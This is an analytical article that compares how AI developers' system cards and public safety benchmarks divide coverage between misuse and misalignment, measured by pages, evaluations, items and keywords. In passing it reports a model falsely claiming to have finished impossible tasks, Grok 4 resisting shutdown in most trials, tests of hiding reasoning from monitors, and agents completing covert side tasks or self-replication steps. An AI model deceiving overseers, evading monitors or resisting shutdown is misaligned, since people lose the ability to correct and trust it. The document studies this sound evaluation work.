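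Counting only the sections on biology and cyber understates the pages on misuse in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has another nine pages on whether the model refuses harmful requests or helps with malicious use of AI agents. Including them lowers the ratio of misalignment pages to misuse pages from 1.7 to 1.3. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has a chapter of at least 11 pages on safeguards, mostly against misuse for biology or cyberattacks. Including it lowers that card's ratio from 0.9 to 0.6.

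One page of the OpenAI chapter describes an automated search for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do things it would normally refuse. OpenAI used computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip for this search.

Anthropic's greater emphasis on misalignment remains after these changes to the rule. But longer sections do not necessarily mean better testing. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in July 2026, citing its broader set of evaluations and its work with outside testers, though it gave Anthropic the same letter grade.

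### Growth in pages and growth in share

The table shows both page counts and shares for four cards, since a subject can gain pages while its share of the card falls. For every card except Sonnet 4.5, the total is the last page number listed in the contents, so the card may be slightly longer.

| Card | Total pages | Misalignment pages | Share of whole card | Share of pages on the four domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
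| Claude Opus 4 | 124 | 43 | 35% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 147 | 69 | 47% | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 210 | 52 | 25% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 | 79 | 20 | 25% | 38% |

Fable 5.1's card has nine more pages on misalignment than Opus 4's, but misalignment's share of the whole card fell from 35% to 25%. Its share of the pages on the four domains is almost exactly the same in both cards, so the lower percentage alone doesn't show that Anthropic lost interest in the subject.

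The whole-card share fell because Anthropic added other material. Fable 5.1's card is 63 pages longer than Sonnet 4.5's. Of those pages, 40 are a new section of benchmark results in subjects such as coding, mathematics and healthcare. Another 18 were added to the chapter on model welfare, which covers whether the model might have interests of its own, and the remaining five are a new appendix. The pages on the four domains fell from 106 to 91, while the sections on refusals and on the safety of AI agents grew by a combined 15 pages.

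OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card both give misalignment about a quarter of their pages, so the two companies look alike on that measure. But Anthropic's card has 1.7 pages on misalignment for every page on misuse, while OpenAI's has 0.9. The shares are similar because OpenAI's card contains less material on unrelated subjects.

Between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards, the number of pages on the four domains doubled from 26 to 53, but the balance among the domains changed little. Misalignment grew from nine pages to 20, which raised its share only from 35% to 38%. Self-improvement grew fastest, from four pages to 11.

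Cards have not grown steadily either. Willison (2026) reports in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that the Fable 5 card, from June 2026, is 319 pages long. The Fable 5.1 card, released less than three months later, was about a third shorter. A comparison ending in June would therefore show faster growth than one ending in September.

Anthropic also now makes some of its arguments about misalignment mainly outside its system cards. Its August 2026 risk report has a misalignment chapter of at least 67 pages (pages 17 to 83), longer than the alignment assessment in Fable 5.1's card. In the chapter, Anthropic argues step by step that catastrophic harm from a misaligned model is unlikely, and describes how it monitors its own staff's use of the models. Fable 5.1's card has a three-page update to that argument rather than a full restatement.

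This may explain part of the fall from 69 misalignment pages in Sonnet 4.5's card to 52 in Fable 5.1's. A fair comparison would need to add the whole risk report to the card's total, not just the 67 pages, because the report also covers biological and chemical weapons.

The number of pages Anthropic gives to autonomy has also fallen, from 12 in both 2025 cards to nine, and the evidence has changed. Most of the section in the Opus 4 card described separate tasks, such as speeding up code, training a small language model or teaching a simulated four-legged robot to move. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic relies more on judgements about how the model falls short of human researchers and on measures of how fast the company's own research is progressing.

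A short section can still contain a disputed decision. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the next card in the series in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted Anthropic's conclusions on biology and, tentatively, on misalignment, but rejected its decision that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research. He disagreed partly because METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

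### The cards of October and November 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Its system card has the same main sections in the same order as Fable 5.1's: framework tests, cyber, safeguards, agent safety, and alignment.

The alignment section appears to have changed the most. Mowshowitz, who concentrates on what is new in each card, gave alignment 19 of the 37 headings in his review. Biology and cyber got one each. The new material includes tests of "goal-guarding" and of whether the model would publish harmful content to public software registries. A reviewer's headings partly reflect his own interests, so they are weak evidence about page counts, but nothing in them suggests that Anthropic has cut back on misalignment.

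OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, puts the framework tests for biology, cyber and self-improvement near the front. In the GPT-6 Astra card, those tests came after 70 pages, most of them on alignment and monitorability. The new order makes the tracked dangers more prominent, but it doesn't show how many pages they take up.

The new layout also makes the safeguards chapter harder to classify. According to the outline in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the chapter now includes threat modelling for AI self-improvement, which sets out how that capability could lead to harm. Counting the whole chapter as misuse is roughly right for GPT-5.6, but under the new layout it would also count some material on autonomy as misuse.

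Google DeepMind last updated its card for Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026, so earlier counts may be out of date.

### Domains with no pages

Some developers report nothing on a whole domain. In the spring of 2026, xAI's card for Grok 4.20 had no section on the model's skill at AI research, and the Future of Life Institute called this one of the "gaping holes" in the company's testing. That skill is relevant to loss of control, which xAI lists as one of its two main risks.

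DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had a larger gap. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists "None" for biological and chemical tests of DeepSeek's R1 model. A year later, the Institute gave DeepSeek an F for risk assessment, along with the Chinese companies Alibaba and Z.ai and the French company Mistral. That grade also reflects factors such as outside review and rewards for finding flaws, so an F does not prove that a company ran no tests. The Institute credited Alibaba with disclosing more about its models' misalignment than other Chinese developers did.

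Even the companies with the longest cards leave gaps in their coverage. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks in the EU Code of Practice, but GPT-5.6's contents page has no heading for it. Fable 5.1's card has two pages on it, about a test where the model runs an influence campaign against simulated people. xAI's cards include a section on manipulation but omit AI research.

A developer may have tested a model even if it has published no pages about the tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the model still had no model card. A spokesperson told the magazine that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. A count made that day would have given Google zero pages in every domain.

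The first card Google then published was six pages long. According to Fortune, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called its information on safety tests "meager". By July 2025 the card had grown to 17 pages, and Google had published a separate paper on deceptive alignment. Testing of this one model thus appeared to rise from nothing to a modest amount within a few months, although Google says it did much of the work before the release.

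## Does counting evaluations give the same answer as counting pages?

Counting evaluations can reverse the result of counting pages. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), misalignment has more pages than biology, cyber or autonomy, but it ties with autonomy for the fewest named evaluations. Counting the separate questions and tasks inside each evaluation changes the order again.

### Named evaluations in the GPT-5.5 card

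The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index has a numbered list of tests for each kind of danger. For GPT-5.5, the lists have nine entries under biology and chemistry, five under cyber, four under autonomy (which OpenAI calls "AI self-improvement") and four under misalignment.

Counting the card's headings gives higher totals than counting index entries, because the index merges some headings. For instance, UK AISI, US CAISI and the security company Irregular, all outside organisations, tested the model's hacking skills. Each has its own heading in the card, but they share one index entry. OpenAI's overview table for biology covers only its seven in-house tests. Someone counting biology evaluations in the same card could therefore report seven, nine or ten.

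| Unit | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | Autonomy | Misalignment | Misalignment per unit of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 7 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 0.7 |
| Entries in the index | 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Headings in the card | 10 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 0.3 |

As before, misuse means biology and chemistry plus cyber. The five misalignment headings leave out one on how well OpenAI's own monitor works.

Misalignment comes first by pages, third by headings and joint last by index entries. The other three domains stay in the same order on all three counts. Misalignment's rank changes because OpenAI gives it nearly two pages per heading, compared with less than one for biology. Most of the biology tests get a short description and a chart or table of scores. The discussion of whether a monitor can follow the model's reasoning takes about four pages, partly because scores had fallen on two tests involving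 health questions and OpenAI's staff read individual answers to find out why. A page count therefore partly reflects how much explanation a test needs.

OpenAI's card for a companion model, GPT-5.5 Instant, shows the same thing on a smaller scale. It has four biology headings instead of ten, a 60% drop, but about four pages on biology instead of seven, which is a smaller drop.

### Entries for other developers

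The index has similar lists for four other American models. The table counts only the main numbered entries. xAI's Grok 4.1 dates from November 2025, and the list for Gemini 3.1 Pro draws partly on Google's earlier report on Gemini 3 Pro.

| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | Autonomy | Misalignment | Misalignment entries per misuse entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.3 |
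| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 3 | 4 | 4, with misalignment | See autonomy | 0.6 at most |
| Grok 4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.3 |

All five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, have more entries on misuse than on misalignment. However, three other Anthropic cards have more pages on misalignment than on misuse.

These numbers could easily change, because some of the entries aren't tests. One of the three autonomy entries for Gemini 3.1 Pro records two tasks that Google left out because they require internet access. One of Meta's three biology entries is the "overall interpretation" of the results. The misalignment list for Opus 4.7 includes background expectations about the model and an analysis of the ways it could cause harm, which are steps in an argument rather than tests.

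Entries also vary in how many tests they cover. The two cyber entries for Opus 4.7 cover four tests, because three share one number. Two of its misalignment entries cover seven. Counting tests instead of entries gives nine for misuse and seven for misalignment, or nine of each if Anthropic's monitoring during training and after release counts as two more. The misalignment list also omits UK AISI's alignment tests of Opus 4.7, which the Future of Life Institute mentions elsewhere in the index.

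Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. OpenAI has three times as many biology entries as Meta, but Meta has nearly three times as many pages on biology. The most likely explanation is that the index lists OpenAI's tests one by one and Meta's by broad category.

### Counting questions and tasks

Counting the items inside each evaluation, such as questions, hacking challenges or bugs to fix, can avoid arguments over what counts as an evaluation. OpenAI gives enough detail to do this for about half of its in-house tests of GPT-5.5.

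| Test | Domain | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Biology | 350 questions |
| Errors in published lab protocols | Biology | 108 questions |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | Biology | 156 questions (52 protocols, three each) |
| Picking out proteins that bind to a target | Biology | 492 binding sites |
| Designing DNA sequences | Biology | 550 prompts (11 proteins, 50 each) |
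| Attacking web applications | Cyber | 34 challenges |
| Attacking simulated networks | Cyber | 15 scenarios |
| Machine-learning competitions | Autonomy | 30 competitions |
| Debugging OpenAI's research | Autonomy | 41 bugs and 6 alignment audits |
| Diagnosing delays to OpenAI's projects | Autonomy | 20 bottlenecks |
| Controlling its own written reasoning | Misalignment | More than 13,000 tasks |

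If each binding site counts as one problem, biology has 1,656 items, cyber 49, autonomy 97 and misalignment more than 13,000. Misalignment is now far ahead, and cyber has dropped below autonomy to last place. There are more than seven misalignment items for every misuse item, compared with 0.3 misalignment entries per misuse entry in the index.

Misalignment's lead comes from a single test suite, CoT-Control. Each of its tasks combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about how the model should write its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. A low score is reassuring because it suggests the model would struggle to disguise its reasoning from a monitor. Researchers can produce thousands of such tasks by pairing problems with instructions, so the total is a poor measure of the work that went into them. Without this suite, misalignment falls to third place,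 because its only other items with a published count are 84 transcripts that OpenAI used to test its monitor.

One extra benchmark can have a similar effect on the cyber total. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic used CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks that ask the model to reproduce a known software flaw. If OpenAI had also reported CyberGym results, its cyber total would have risen from 49 to 1,556, almost as many as for biology.

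The same benchmark can also count as a safety test for one company but not another. Z.ai reports that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, but the Future of Life Institute judged this result unrelated to risk assessment. Counting items could therefore make Z.ai appear to do far more cyber testing than OpenAI, even though the institute found no cyber risk assessment from Z.ai.

Items also differ in difficulty. Each of the 20 bottlenecks took a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve, and the 41 bugs took experienced researchers hours or days. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which it estimated would take an expert 20 hours. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts. A count of items gives this attack the same weight as a multiple-choice question about virology.

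Counting attempts instead of items is no better, because the number of attempts depends partly on how precise a result the testers wanted. OpenAI ran each of its 15 network scenarios 16 times and each of the 34 web challenges three times, so the 49 cyber items become 342 attempts.

Some important tests have no items to count, so they add nothing to the item count. One is VulnLMP, OpenAI's most open-ended cyber evaluation, in which GPT-5.5 spent days at a time looking for exploitable flaws in widely used software, including browsers. It found promising leads but never produced a complete working attack on its own. This was important evidence for OpenAI's decision that the model had not reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its framework.

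### What one evaluation can contain

Evaluations are a poor unit for counting because they involve very different amounts and kinds of work. One of OpenAI's alignment tests used records of the company's internal coding agents. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 continue the agents' work from partway through, with a simulator standing in for outside systems, and a monitor graded what it did. OpenAI doesn't give the number of samples, but it reports that 0.01% of them reached the second-highest level of severity, so there were probably at least several thousand. A single automated alignment audit can also include thousands of conversations.

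Apollo Research's work on GPT-5.5 also has one heading, although it covered sandbagging, deception and the ability to sabotage work. In one task, the model falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming job in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Counting headings gives Apollo's whole investigation the same weight as OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.5's biochemistry knowledge with its predecessor's.

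Hacking challenges are easier to split into separate tests. Anthropic's cyber results for Opus 4.7 come from three separately named tests: a set of capture-the-flag challenges, CyberGym, and a test of attacks on the Firefox browser. OpenAI puts all its capture-the-flag challenges under one heading, although they cover five kinds of problem, including cryptography and web attacks. It used to report separate results for high-school, college and professional challenges, but now reports only the professional ones because models have become so capable. The number of results therefore fell from three to one, even though OpenAI kept the hardest challenges.

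A count of headings can also miss changes. After releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI paused two tests of whether a monitor can follow a model's reasoning, including one about scheming, until it could improve them. Both tests belonged to a larger suite, so the number of headings stayed the same.

Biology entries vary in a different way, because many involve people. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts try to get dangerous help from the model. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, spent about a week testing two early versions of GPT-5.5 with automated tests and long conversations. OpenAI's list also includes a "bug bounty", a programme that invites researchers to look for ways around the model's biology safeguards. It had only just started, so the card has no results.

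The most demanding entry in the index is a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did physical laboratory work with help from either AI models or only the internet. The index lists it among the biology tests for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the Google model in the trial was Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the nine companies put the flagship model that the index assessed through an "uplift" trial, which measures how much a model helps people cause harm.

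Researchers who count evaluations across many cards also have to decide what counts as one evaluation. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found 519 in 75 system cards, or about seven per card, whereas GPT-5.5's card has 22 or 26 in just four domains. Either the typical card has far fewer tests than GPT-5.5's, or the study grouped tests more broadly.

### Bias, privacy and other social effects

Counts of misuse and misalignment tests leave out a good deal of other testing. For example, GPT-5.5's card includes a bias test that uses more than 600 prompts to check whether the model treats users with typically male names differently from users with typically female names. The test has more items than the cyber and autonomy tests in the table combined, but it takes up only about a page.

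*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* is the largest study of such testing, covering 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 evaluations by outsiders. Its seven subjects are bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour behind data and content moderation.

The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on each subject instead of counting evaluations. A report got 0 if it did not mention the subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. This avoids having to decide where one evaluation ends and the next begins. But the scores measure the quality of reporting rather than the amount of testing, so one well-described test scores higher than ten tests with no explanation.

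An earlier version of *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which included 183 post-release sources, gave developers' own reports an average score of 0.72 and outside evaluations 2.62. The sampling probably explains part of that gap. The paper found outside evaluations by searching for papers and leaderboards on each subject, so most of them were bound to have something to report, but it included developers' documents whether or not they mentioned the subject.

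Differences among developers are easier to interpret because all of them faced the same test. Across all seven subjects, Meta averaged 1.18, Google 1.17, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Anthropic publishes long system cards but evidently doesn't report in detail on everything. Only about 12% of developers' reports covered data and moderation labour at all, a subject outsiders can hardly study without the developer's help.

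Average reporting on environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The study also describes a decline in reporting on bias, but that decline is less steady. The average for bias rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the next, its highest since early 2023. Some quarters include only a few models, so one detailed report can change the average a lot.

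The study cannot show whether developers moved their effort from social effects to catastrophic risks. Its scores exclude reports by UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research because these mostly concern other subjects, such as biosecurity. The developers interviewed for the study gave different reasons for the gaps. One said their company played down bias because of the political climate, and another said companies avoid reporting their environmental impact because the figures might make them look bad.

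### Counting by keyword

Reading hundreds of documents takes a long time, so some researchers use a computer to search them for keywords instead. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Open-weight models are ones anyone can download and run. The researchers took 12 risk categories from a framework by NIST, the American standards agency, and listed keywords for each. A model counted towards a category if its model card contained at least one of that category's keywords.

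Information security was the most common category, with 288 models, followed by CBRN risks with 256 and harmful bias with 183. On the face of it, the documentation for more than half of the most popular open models discusses weapons of mass destruction.

The keyword list makes that very doubtful. The CBRN keywords include "danger" and any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentions a model's "multilingual capabilities" counts as mentioning CBRN risks. The information security keywords include "capabilities" and "availability", so the same card counts there too. The two highest totals, for CBRN and information security, may therefore include cards that cover neither subject.

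The same list would misclassify terms in a frontier system card. The section on AI self-improvement in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card refers to a "High capability threshold", which the list would count as a CBRN term. Its description of a programming test mentions the agent's "code environment", which the list would count under environmental impacts.

Even a correct match doesn't show that anyone ran a test. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often contain only general warnings, such as that a model may produce harmful content, with no account of what the developer tested. A vague mention like this scores 1 out of 3 in the social-impact study, but it adds as much to a keyword count as a detailed evaluation does.

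The keyword study is more useful for comparing documentation across developers, which it was designed to do. Cards from Meta and Google contained more of the keywords than those for Alibaba's Qwen models, and a model's popularity was almost unrelated to the number of keywords in its card.

The keyword count cannot be used to compare misuse with misalignment, because none of its 12 categories covers misalignment. The keywords include "weapon", "malware" and "phishing", but not "deception", "sabotage" or "scheming". A card could have 50 pages on whether a model deceives its developers and be counted only under other categories, most likely CBRN and information security if it used the word "capabilities".

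## What do collections of public benchmarks cover?

The public benchmarks that developers quote most often contain almost nothing on weapons, hacking or loss of control. Benchmarks built to test the safety of AI agents do cover these dangers, and those published since the start of 2025 focus more on misalignment than earlier ones did. Neither kind is a good guide to what frontier developers test before a release, because much of that testing uses specialised or private material.

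### Sorting 194,955 questions

The largest count is *Bench-2-CoP*, from August 2025. The researchers wanted to know whether a developer could rely on public benchmarks to show that it had assessed the risks in the EU Code of Practice. They listed 23 benchmarks that appear in the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and chose five of them:

- MMLU, with 115,700 exam-style questions in 57 subjects.
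- BBQ, with 58,492 questions about social bias.
- CommonsenseQA, with 10,962 questions that need everyday knowledge.
- Big Bench Hard, with 6,511 questions from tasks that models once found difficult.
- TruthfulQA, with 790 questions that tempt a model to repeat common falsehoods.

They added Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions by subject experts, although none of the companies' documents mentioned it.

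Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, then labelled every question with the capabilities and propensities it tested, from a list of 13 capabilities and nine propensities. A question could have several labels or none. The model labelled 31 questions as tests of offensive cyber skills, 17 as tests of CBRN weapons capability and five as tests of autonomy. It labelled none as tests of evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. It labelled 104,640 as tests of hallucination (stating false information as fact) and 56,249 as tests of bias.

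To check these labels, five experts labelled a sample of 597 questions. The model's labels agreed well with theirs, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. But dangerous subjects are so rare in the six benchmarks that the sample probably contained none. By the model's own counts, the sample had about a one in seven chance of including even one question on cyber or CBRN. The kappas therefore show that the model could recognise common subjects such as bias, but they are little evidence of whether it could recognise a question about weapons.

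The experts' own labels are also hard to assess, because most questions have labels from only one expert. Two or more experts labelled a fifth of the questions, but the researchers don't report how often those experts agreed.

The labels also seem to have been applied more loosely to some subjects than to others. The researchers acknowledge that most of the hallucination questions are ordinary factual questions from MMLU, which count because a wrong answer is a false statement. This partly explains their conclusion that benchmarks focus on propensities far more than on capabilities. There are about 201,000 propensity labels and 11,696 capability labels. All but about 4,000 of the propensity labels are for hallucination, bias or unreliability, which few people who worry about misalignment have in mind.

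### Problems with the risk totals

The Code doesn't specify which capabilities and propensities contribute to each of its four risks, so the researchers made their own list for each risk and added up the questions.

| Risk | Total | Share of all questions | Questions closest to the risk | Largest other components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 | Hallucination, bias |
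| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 | Harmful use of capabilities (1,857), lawlessness (1,353) |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 | Lawlessness (1,353) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 31 | Misalignment (813) |

Even the small percentages in the table overstate how much the benchmarks cover loss of control. The 813 misalignment questions, which make up 96% of the loss-of-control total, mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model can answer such questions correctly and still deceive its developers. Excluding the misalignment questions leaves 31 on loss of control: 15 on power-seeking, 11 on whether a model knows its own limits, and the five on autonomy.

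The CBRN total depends on how the model labelled Humanity's Last Exam. It labelled 1,852 of the exam's 2,500 questions as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and gave the same number a hallucination label. The exam consists of difficult academic questions and puzzles. In the one example that the paper works through, the model being tested has to push a boulder across a grid. A labelling error therefore seems more likely than the researchers' interpretation, which is that the exam is unusually forward-looking.

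The totals also add up labels rather than questions, so a question with two relevant labels counts twice. The same 1,353 "lawlessness" questions appear under both cyber and CBRN.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Misalignment has 813 questions in one table and 824 in another, and hallucination has 104,640 or 106,680. According to the text, MMLU has no questions on autonomy, but a table lists four of the five autonomy questions as coming from MMLU. These discrepancies are too small to affect the main finding.

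The choice of total matters much more when comparing the two risks. The paper's totals give 0.2 loss-of-control questions for every question on cyber or CBRN. Counting only the questions closest to each risk gives 0.6, based on 31 loss-of-control questions and 48 on cyber or CBRN, out of nearly 195,000 questions.

### The gap between public benchmarks and frontier testing

*Bench-2-CoP* shows that six well-known benchmarks are nearly useless for assessing catastrophic risks, but not that developers fail to assess those risks. OpenAI and Anthropic had both used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, which the researchers included in their initial list of 23 but left out of the final six.

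Adding a single specialised benchmark would greatly change the counts. The 350-question virology test that OpenAI used for GPT-5.5 would raise the CBRN count from 17 to 367. CyberGym, the collection of software flaws that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.7, would raise the cyber count from 31 to 1,538. RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks related to self-replication, appeared in April 2025, four months before the researchers reported that self-replication had no coverage.

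Including CyberGym would hardly change the percentages, however. MMLU is so large that direct tests of hacking would still make up less than 1% of the questions.

The researchers anticipated this objection. They chose benchmarks that developers commonly cite in public, and they argue that specialised tests by groups such as METR and Apollo Research are often confidential and fall outside any standard system of public accountability. That is a fair point about compliance, since outsiders cannot rerun a test without seeing the questions. But the evidence doesn't support the paper's suggestion that developers are "flying blind" about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published three months before the paper, covered both CBRN weapons and autonomy.

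*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) argues that the number of evaluations cannot show whether a risk is well covered, but that finding none is a clear sign that nobody can yet test for it. This holds only if the search covers the whole field.

Specialised tests also have gaps. Apollo Research (2024) described the dangerous-capability tests of the time as mostly a "spot check", which gave some evidence about each risk without covering it properly. One reason was that a single good set of tests could occupy a small team full-time for months. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory.

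### Safety benchmarks for AI agents

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) counted whole benchmarks instead of questions. They found 40, published between April 2023 and March 2026, that test whether AI agents (systems that use software tools and act over many steps) behave safely. They recorded which of ten risks each benchmark was mainly designed to test.

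The table groups their results by the year each benchmark first appeared. Some benchmarks have more than one main risk, so the rows add up to more than 40.

| Main risk | 2023–2024 | 2025–March 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct misuse | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Memory and stored data | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Misalignment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Autonomy and control | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Several agents interacting | 1 | 8 | 9 |
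| Tool misuse | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Physical and wider environment | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Privacy | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Robustness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All benchmarks | 13 | 27 | 40 |

The headings can mislead readers. For example, "tool misuse" refers to mistakes by the agent, such as emailing the wrong person, and has little to do with people misusing AI.

Ten benchmarks mainly concern misalignment or autonomy and four concern direct misuse, a ratio of 2.5. But people also carry out prompt injection and plant false information in an agent's memory, which most of the memory benchmarks test. Counting benchmarks for both kinds of attack as misuse raises the misuse total to 15 and lowers the ratio to 0.7.

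Both ratios understate public work on misuse because Li and colleagues excluded benchmarks that measure skill without assessing safety and benchmarks that don't involve agents. This excludes pure hacking tests such as CyberGym and question sets such as the virology test, which are the main public tools for measuring whether a model could help an attacker.

The six benchmarks on autonomy and control vary a good deal. RepliBench tests a capability, namely the separate steps of self-replication, such as stealing the model's own files. SHADE-Arena gives an agent a harmful side task and checks whether it can finish it while appearing harmless to a monitor. The other four mostly test propensities:

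- AgentMisalignment looks for behaviour such as avoiding oversight, resisting shutdown and sandbagging.
- PropensityBench has 5,874 scenarios in which a model could choose a dangerous tool. Most of its subjects, such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, usually come up under misuse, but here the question is what the model itself would do.
- The benchmark on scheming tests whether agents try to preserve themselves, gain resources or protect their goals.
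- The benchmark on shutdown resistance ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. One of them, Grok 4, resisted being shut down in 97% of trials.

These tests are newer and less settled than most of the others. Only one of the six had passed peer review by early 2026, and all of them use simulated or isolated environments. Results can depend on small details of the set-up. In the scheming benchmark, removing one tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%.

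The classification relies mainly on the paper's first author, who assigned the risks before three language models reviewed the assignments. The models suggested no change to 99.1% of them, but they had access to the existing answers, so, as Li and colleagues also note, this is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent coders.

Having a benchmark for a risk also isn't enough to establish how models compare on it. Li and colleagues compared the results of 12 models on four benchmarks: one on misuse, two on prompt injection and one on misalignment. Agreement between the four rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on the misuse and misalignment benchmarks but the safest on one of the injection benchmarks.

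That result is less dramatic than it looks, because all but two models scored zero on the other injection benchmark, so that benchmark could hardly rank them. The comparison also left out all six benchmarks on autonomy and control.

### Experiments on loss of control

Much of the best-known research on misalignment consists of individual experiments, which a count of benchmarks misses. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 assessments. RepliBench is the only one of the 19 studies that is also among the 40 agent benchmarks.

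Strategic deception had the most assessments, with seven, followed by situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) with six. Autonomous replication had two. These counts don't measure how much research exists on each subject, because the reviewers chose studies partly for their influence and stopped searching in August 2025.

Three reviewers rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. They then combined these ratings with the direction of the results:

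| Property | Assessments | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible |

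These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not estimates of probability. Replication is rated "speculative" because the two studies of it reached different conclusions. One reported that models could copy themselves, while RepliBench suggested that they still fell short. No study received the top rating for whether its findings would hold in the real world. The reviewers think this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, since a fully realistic test of an escaping model would itself be dangerous.

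The judgement on situational awareness is out of date because it is based on models available up to mid-2025. The output of later models, such as Claude 4.6, has often included remarks that the model was being tested.

The ratings also involved a lot of personal judgement. All three reviewers gave the same score in 60% of cases, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was 0.24. Kappa was low partly because most scores were "proceed with caution". Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by such skew, was 0.67. To test how much the judgement mattered, the reviewers considered how a stricter and a more lenient rater would score the properties. Under the stricter rater, six of the eight properties would be speculative, while strategic deception would stay weakly plausible.

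Uuk and colleagues say they concentrated on capabilities partly because research on propensities "remains sparse". Yet several of their eight properties, including reward hacking and self-preservation, describe what a model tends to do. They acknowledge that capabilities and propensities can be hard to separate. Classifying the same 19 studies by the usual definitions would probably reveal more research on propensities than the reviewers' description suggests.

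### The shift since 2024

The earliest of these collections, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), has no category for misalignment. It sorts more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023 into six areas: toxic or unfair content, misinformation, leaks of private or hazardous information, malicious use, harm to people's autonomy, and social and environmental damage. An example of harm to people's autonomy is an AI companion nudging a user into unsafe behaviour.

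A count by these headings would find no misalignment tests, even though a few relevant ones already existed. MACHIAVELLI, one of the two agent benchmarks from 2023, used text-based games to test whether agents would behave unethically to earn a higher score. OpenAI also reported the GPT-4 replication test that year. The survey is therefore better evidence of how researchers at Google DeepMind thought about safety than of how much misalignment testing existed.

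In its summary of an earlier version of this work, Google DeepMind (2023) reported that 85.6% of the evaluations focused on "capability", 9.1% on how people interact with AI and 5.3% on wider effects. "Capability" here covered any test of a system's outputs on their own, including tests for bias and toxic language, so the 85.6% figure doesn't show that testers neglected propensities.

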